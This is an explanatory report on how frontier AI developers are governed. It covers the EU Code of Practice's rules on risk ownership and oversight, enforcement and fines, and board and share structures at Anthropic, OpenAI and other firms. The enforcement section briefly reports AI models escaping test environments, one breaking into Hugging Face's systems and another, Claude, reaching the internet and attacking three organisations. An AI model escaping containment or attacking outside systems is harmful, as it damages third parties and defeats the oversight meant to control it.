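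The ownership rule makes the people who create the risk responsible for it, because a head of research can change how the company trains a model and a separate safety department often can't. If a safety department owned the risk, researchers could also treat it as somebody else's problem. But the people who create the risk also have the strongest reasons to launch, so the Code adds others to watch them.

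Measure 8.1 gives none of these people a veto over a release. A signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again, but it sets the criteria for that judgement in its own framework. The Code also doesn't specify what happens when the head of research and the chief risk officer disagree.

The wording has caused enough doubt that the European Commission published a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The analysis appeared in late October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began.

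### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the resources that go to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Governance rules rarely include computing power, but it is important because safety testers need the same scarce chips that researchers use to train the next model.

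The measure requires only that resources be "appropriate for the systemic risks" and sets no minimum, but it still gives the Commission a basis for asking about them. If a signatory dissolved its testing team, its management would have to explain how the people responsible for risk could still do their jobs. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its testing team, which OpenAI denied.

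Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The Code lists seven possible signs of such a culture. They include that leaders explain the safety framework to staff, that employees can challenge decisions, and that safety staff have enough independence and the right incentives to assess a model without bias. Other signs are that the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy each year and does not retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities.

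The signs are only examples, though separate EU law also protects whistleblowers. The most useful ones for a director are probably those that produce evidence, such as an anonymous survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so, or employees' use of the internal reporting channels. Under the Code, if a board hears of no complaints in a year, that would be a reason to check whether people are afraid to complain.

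### The four roles at an imaginary developer

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what a complete framework could look like for a hypothetical developer. A smaller example is enough to show how the roles fit together.

Suppose a developer called Halden has nine directors, seven of whom do not work for the company. Three of those seven form a risk committee, which has the oversight role. The head of research owns the risks that arise in training, and the head of product owns those that arise from customers' use of the models. The chief risk officer, an executive who runs no research or products, supports and monitors both of them. The head of internal audit provides assurance to the risk committee.

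Halden's testers then find that a new model can break into the control systems of a power grid. The head of research has to deal with the danger, perhaps by retraining the model to refuse such tasks. The chief risk officer assesses whether the retraining worked. The head of internal audit checks that the required tests took place and that everyone followed the framework, and reports the findings to the risk committee. The committee considers whether the whole process is good enough and presses the chief executive if it isn't.

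Some combinations of these jobs would defeat the purpose:

- **Head of research and chief risk officer.** The person who wants to launch the model would also judge whether it was safe enough. The conditions for the presumption expressly rule this out.
- **Chief risk officer and head of internal audit.** This person would be checking their own risk assessments. Commitment 8 does not forbid the combination in so many words, but the board would get very little assurance from it.
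- **Chief executive and chair of the risk committee.** The committee exists to oversee the executives, and the most powerful of them would set its agenda.

Other combinations of duties are harmless. For example, Halden's head of research can both manage a risk and lead the response when something goes wrong, because both tasks fall under ownership in the Code.

Halden's chief risk officer will not be independent if the chief executive can fire that person for being inconvenient, even if their job titles are separate. Commitment 8 mentions dismissal only as a form of retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. EU banking law goes further and bars a large bank from removing its head of risk management without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. Halden could adopt the same rule voluntarily, which would probably protect the risk officer's independence better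 than a longer job description would.

### What signing commits a company to

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

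The Commission also cannot fine a company simply for breaking the Code. If Halden had signed but left the monitoring role empty, the Commission would have to show that it had breached a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The empty post would be good evidence of that breach, though Halden could argue that it had managed the risk well without a monitor.

Signing does let the Commission see how a company has organised itself. A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it internally. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessments and show them to the office on request. If an executive overrules the chief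 risk officer, the office should therefore be able to find a record of it.

Signatories need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but lets them redact sensitive material.

Kroet (2025) counted about 26 initial signatories to the Code in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

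xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Since Commitment 8 is in the chapter it signed, xAI has accepted the same management commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has accepted none of them, so it may organise its management as it likes, provided it can satisfy the Commission that it meets the Act's duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

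The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that during that year OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other signatories joined a group led by the AI Office to support the Code's implementation.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

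OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

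The Commission was blunter in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

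Follow-up questions in November covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Changes to those practices are management decisions, but the topics officials have named in public do not include whether either company has filled the four roles in Commitment 8.

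On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

A case could fail because the Act exempts research activities, and both breaches happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that reading, since it requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, but a voluntary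 code can't extend the Act. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission could have little power over a board's decisions about its most dangerous unreleased models.

Enforcement also depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them. In November the Future Society and other campaign groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Their concern seems right for Commitment 8 in particular. A company can easily supply an organisation chart with four names on it, but officials would learn little from it about whether anyone listens to the chief risk officer.

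### What a violation could cost

The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. American penalties have fixed caps, so they shrink relative to a company's revenue as it grows. The table applies each law to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

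| Law | Maximum penalty | For this company | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.002%, then 0.006% |

The company earns the Commission's maximum fine of $1.5 billion in about eleven days, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation in less than eleven minutes. California's attorney general would have to prove 1,500 violations, each warranting the maximum penalty, to match one maximum fine from the Commission.

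Even the maximum European fine may not change a company's decision to release a model. Suppose managers expect a new model to raise revenue by 10%, or about $417 million a month, and consider releasing it a month earlier by skipping a month of safety tests. If they cared only about money, and ignored costs and reputation, a $1.5 billion fine would deter them only if they thought it more than about 28% likely. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and it must keep fines proportionate, so managers might reasonably think a maximum fine much less likely than that.

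Losing access to the European market could cost the company far more than the fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it $10 billion a year. A credible threat of having to withdraw a model may therefore influence a board more than the fine does.

All these penalties apply to companies, not to the directors or executives who made the decision. A director of a Delaware corporation might still face a *Caremark* claim for knowingly letting the company break European law.

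### From Seoul to Paris

Before any of these laws applied, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks, and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to meet their other commitments. Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu signed these commitments but not the EU's Code.

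The Seoul text named no posts or committees and gave no authority the power to check compliance. Signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many did, but Mistral and five others on METR's list still had not by December 2025. Earlier that year, Mistral had made a firmer commitment by signing the EU's Code, which requires it to write a framework and give it to the AI Office if it provides a model with systemic risk.

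Commitment 8 addresses the same issues as the Seoul promise on accountability, but in much more detail, and a regulator can question companies about it. Governments still collect voluntary pledges. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

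### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to identify and mitigate risks and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the country. The law does not require a board committee or a responsible executive for these models. Its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

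China comes closer to making managers personally responsible, though mainly through general security laws. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that operate networks to name a person responsible for cybersecurity, and for some violations the authorities can fine the managers directly responsible. China's rules on generative AI also require many services offered to the public to undergo security assessments and register. These rules focus more on content and data than on the catastrophic risks that Western safety frameworks address, so the named manager may have little to do with deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

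The United Kingdom has followed what the lawyer Fabian Teichmann calls a "pro-innovation, context-driven approach", under which existing regulators apply general law in their own fields. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. Under general company law, the directors of Google DeepMind's British company must exercise reasonable care and have regard to the company's effect on the community. But they owe those duties to the company, which Alphabet ultimately owns. If the directors approved a dangerous model that Alphabet wanted to release, nobody with the right to sue would have much reason to do so.

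## Who appoints and removes the directors

How long a board can resist its investors or its chief executive depends largely on who elects the directors, which none of these laws regulates. At an ordinary Delaware company, stockholders with a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors at the next annual meeting without giving a reason. For example, if five of nine directors voted to hold back a model that would earn $400 million a month, investors with 60% of the votes could replace those five with directors willing to approve the release.

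When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that directors generally put stockholders' financial interests first because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

To control its executives, a board must be able to dismiss the chief executive and keep the company running afterwards, which voting rules alone do not ensure. OpenAI's board could not do both in 2023.

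### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's investors had no vote on its directors in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company without getting a seat on the board.

Three directors had resigned earlier that year, which left six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

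Sutskever later gave a deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors. He also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with him. If the three Altman allies who resigned had still been on the board, the same evidence might never have led to a vote.

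The directors had enough votes to remove Altman, but they lacked the staff's support. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. D'Angelo remained on the board.

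An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weaker evidence of how employees would react if a board dismissed a chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result. The directors also never gave the staff a detailed explanation, and a board with clear evidence of danger might win more support. Even so, directors whom investors do not elect can lose to employees who are willing to leave and a business partner ready to hire them.

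### The OpenAI Foundation and its overlapping board

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, has owned about 26% of OpenAI's business since October 2025. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the company. Investors own most of the other 74%, but they could not elect a more aggressive board even if they all wanted one.

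The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, as the directors of many American charities do, under the supervision of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The two boards have nearly the same members. At the restructuring, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Almost all the directors with the power to dismiss the company's board therefore sit on it themselves. If that board approved a reckless release, the Foundation could replace it only if most of the Foundation's directors decided that they had failed in their other role.

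An advantage of sharing directors is that the Foundation's board does not depend on a separate company board for information. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

To address the overlap, OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's requirement that the Foundation have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

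This appointment seems to meet the requirement. An observer can attend board meetings and read the papers but is not a director and cannot vote on a release. The role may make Christiano more useful to the Foundation, because he can hear the company's directors argue before they decide. But he and Kolter cannot remove a company director unless several of that director's colleagues agree.

The arrangement also lasts only as long as the agreement behind it. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms.

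### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic went public with its unusual structure in place. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
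| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | No |

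The general vote covers most matters that stockholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they win even if every other stockholder votes against them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing warns buyers of Class A stock that their votes will generally make no difference.

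The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which might leave them with about 2% of Anthropic, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote.

By contrast, Anthropic's largest business partners cannot vote its directors out. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the flotation, all in non-voting Class N stock. They can still influence the board in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A director thinking about a long delay would have to consider whether the company could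 still meet such targets. There is no evidence that any supplier has used its contracts in this way.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

**Electing directors.** The board has seven seats. The trust fills four and the general vote fills three, so the trustees and the founders can together choose every director. Four of the seven founders can control the Class F votes. If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of the Class A votes went to one candidate, 70% of the Class F votes would too, and the public would in effect decide the election.

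Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the trustees could not get that approval for their candidate during a serious dispute, they would fill only three seats by themselves, one short of a majority.

**After the founders leave.** The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for 90 consecutive days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would then be by far the most powerful shareholder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once.

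Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer for the company even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Anthropic's directors could lawfully weigh other interests against the price of such an offer because the company is a public benefit corporation. The trust makes it harder for disappointed stockholders to replace them afterwards.

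Under Delaware's general rule, directors must first propose an amendment to a company's charter, and stockholders then vote on it. A class of stock normally gets its own vote if the change would damage its rights. At Anthropic, a full board with four trust-appointed directors could decline to propose an amendment, and the founders could vote down one that it did propose. Public stockholders normally could not block an amendment in either way. Before the flotation, Anthropic's charter also protected the trust directly by requiring its consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to convert its Class T share into ordinary stock.

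Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Class E stock therefore gives Anthropic's staff a formal role in a dispute that OpenAI's staff could influence only by threatening to resign. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the other founders and the employees wanted him back, they might be able to defeat the trustees by voting.

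Giving employees a say in the override has some merit, because they know the models better than any trustee does and many joined Anthropic out of concern about AI. But the founders and employees also own a lot of stock, and the trust exists because people with a financial stake may be too lenient in judging a risky release. An override that depends on these two groups is therefore a weak protection against a mistake that would make them both a lot of money.

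### The current directors and trustees

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic had six directors and one empty seat on 7 October 2026, six weeks before the flotation.

| Director | Main role | Who filled the seat before the flotation |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder, who chairs the board | Common stockholders |
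| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders, meaning the outside investors |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust |

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan took the fourth of the trust's seats. They lost that majority in May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned, and the trust had still not replaced him in October. In those months the board had three trust appointees and three other directors. The charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have used his casting vote to defeat the trust's appointees on the release of a model. He would have had a conflict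 on a motion to dismiss him and so no casting vote, but the motion would still have failed if the board split three to three.

The registration statement says that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The trustees can therefore guarantee a working majority only if they fill vacancies quickly, and they were slow to fill them in 2026.

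The flotation also ended the outside investors' right to their own director. Their old seat is now one of three filled by the general vote, so the founders can decide whether Razavi or anyone else holds it. Public investors who hold $2 million of the stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can now sue over the balancing duty, but they can't vote the directors out.

Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to choose board candidates. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust is meant to act as a check on the company's leaders, but in this case its power over the board allows one of them to sit on the committee.

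The trust has four trustees and one vacancy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and the newest trustee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October.

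Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and fill vacancies by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone, so Daniela Amodei will hear about a new trustee in advance. The notice requirement does not give her a veto.

### The dispute over the trust

The main criticism of the trust has been that stockholders might be able to overrule it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and for never showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

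Anthropic had itself disclosed in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and reasoned that a new kind of institution may turn out to have serious faults, and that the trustees might be the last to admit them.

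This is a fair argument for having some override, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept the required majorities secret. An override that needs 95% of stockholders would leave the trust very powerful, while one that needs 55% would make the trustees little more than advisers.

The company's public charter could not resolve the matter. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* read it as preserving the Class T share permanently unless the trust agreed to convert it. loops also found no clause in the charter that would let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October 2026. In that case, stockholders could change the rules of the trust that owns the Class T share without changing the share itself.

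John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the firm Wilson Sonsini were among the lawyers who helped design the trust. Their defence of it, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), presents it as an addition to the public benefit corporation that provides electors who want directors to use the freedom this corporate form allows. An election right can influence directors even if somebody else could in theory take it away, because overriding the trust would be slow, public and embarrassing. That seems right for ordinary disagreements, but it is less reassuring for a dispute over a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars, when stockholders would have the strongest reasons to accept the embarrassment.

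Critics also question the choice of trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, including Christiano, a career AI safety researcher. Only Shah remains from that group, and none of the four current trustees became known for work in AI safety.

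The current trustees have relevant experience. Bernanke ran an institution whose mistakes could damage the whole economy, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which depends more on judging people well than on interpreting a model's test results. But they also have to recognise when a director has misjudged such results, and at least one trustee should be able to do this without help. The vacancy gives them an easy opportunity to appoint someone who can.

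Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that selecting the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He saw the founders' part in choosing the first trustees as either a way to preserve the mission or a reason to question the trustees' independence. The founders probably have less influence over the membership now, because the trustees choose new members themselves. This also means the trustees answer to very few people if they choose badly.

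The filings confirmed that the trust elects four of the seven directors, that its stock does not expire and that existing trustees choose new ones. They also showed that an override exists, as critics had suspected, and that the founders and employees can use it. Before the filings, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, had described the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trust's formal powers are narrower than this suggests. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

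The trustees can advise the board against a release, or replace directors who keep approving releases the trustees consider dangerous. Anthropic's earlier charter also entitled them to advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party, which would give them time to act through their directors. But a company can release a model in an afternoon, faster than trustees can replace directors. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly reserved for the board the decision whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's own safety policy leaves that decision mainly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

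### Founders and ordinary stockholders elsewhere

The other large American developers have no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which owns xAI, through dual-class stock, according to Webull.

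| Company | Who can elect most of the directors | Can outside investors replace the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | No |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Only if the founders disagree or agree to it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No |
| SpaceX | Musk | No |
| Microsoft | Stockholders generally | Yes |
| Amazon | Stockholders generally | Yes |

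The founders' 50.1% at Anthropic gives them three of seven board seats, while Zuckerberg's 60% lets him choose Meta's whole board. Meta's directors could lawfully dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with directors who would reappoint him. He wouldn't need employees' support to return, whereas Altman needed the help of 700 employees at OpenAI. A Meta director who wants to stop a release therefore has to persuade Zuckerberg, or at least avoid a confrontation with him.

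Founder control can also help safety. A founder with a secure voting majority can delay a model for six months despite investors' complaints, while the chief executive of an ordinary company might be removed for doing so. This benefit depends on the founder's view of the danger, and nobody inside the company can overrule a founder who has misjudged it.

Such control is now common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns are not evidence about safety, because they don't measure harm to people from a model's misuse.

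Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, and no single person holds close to a majority of the votes at either company. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, holds less than a tenth of its stock. Both companies' directors all stand for election every year, so shareholders could in principle replace an entire board, whether for allowing a dangerous release or for delaying a profitable model.

Neither is likely to happen over a single model. Most stockholders in such companies are funds that hold hundreds of other stocks and usually vote for the board's own candidates. AI is also only one of several large businesses at each company, and investors who are happy with cloud computing profits have little reason to campaign against the directors over a safety test. The boards of Microsoft and Amazon therefore have considerable freedom in practice, and none of the stockholders who elect them is responsible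 for asking how they use it.

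## Board committees with authority over safety decisions

A full board has little time to study individual models, so directors usually leave the details of risk to a small board committee. Most of these committees read reports and ask questions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also halt a release, and no other leading American developer has publicly given a board committee that power.

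### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with three other directors, one of whom was Altman. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so six of the nine worked for the company they were assessing.

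The review led to an independent committee of directors. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would have the authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Executives would brief the committee on the safety tests for every major release, beginning with the o1 model.

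At that point the board could have abolished the committee at any meeting. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) obtained a signed memorandum of understanding that describes the committee's powers in detail. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments, which Attorney General Kathy Jennings made a condition of not objecting.

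Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements mainly made those powers harder to remove. The committee also stayed with the nonprofit Foundation, so the for-profit company's directors cannot abolish it.

In the memorandum, OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but also promised advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that it may therefore weaken the committee as long as it warns Bonta first. That argument seems weaker than Bonta's, because the first promise would mean very little if OpenAI could end it just by giving notice.

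### What OpenAI undertook to do

The two attorneys general obtained about twenty undertakings. These are the ones that matter most for safety decisions:

| Subject | What OpenAI undertook | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' reasons | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Which issues count |
| Approval | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security | The terms, because OpenAI has not published the contract |
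| Halting releases | The committee may require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | Whether it can also stop training or internal use |
| Information | The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the directors' papers | What the chair sees if executives tell the board nothing |
| Resources | The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much the Foundation has asked for |
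| Yearly report | The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Whether the report must discuss safety decisions |

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation unusually forbids directors to give any weight to stockholders' returns. This replaces their normal duty to balance those returns against other interests. If a month's delay would cost the company $400 million, directors could not weigh the loss to stockholders when deciding whether to delay.

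OpenAI's mission does not oblige its directors to be cautious. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early would help doctors and scientists enough to outweigh the danger. A less scrupulous director could argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research.

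The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreements, says that OpenAI also dropped explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. The change probably makes little difference in an extreme case, because a model that helps someone cause mass deaths plainly doesn't benefit humanity. It could matter in a closer case, where a cautious director could have cited the word "safely".

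The rule on directors' reasons and the committee's approval right both depend on what counts as "safety and security". Suppose OpenAI plans a feature that encourages teenagers to talk to a chatbot for hours. If this is a safety issue, the committee can block it and the directors cannot consider the revenue. Neither restriction applies to a matter of product design alone, so executives have a reason to prefer a narrow definition. Kolter described a broad one to O'Brien, covering users' mental health as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the memorandum doesn't define the term, and a later chair might take a narrower view.

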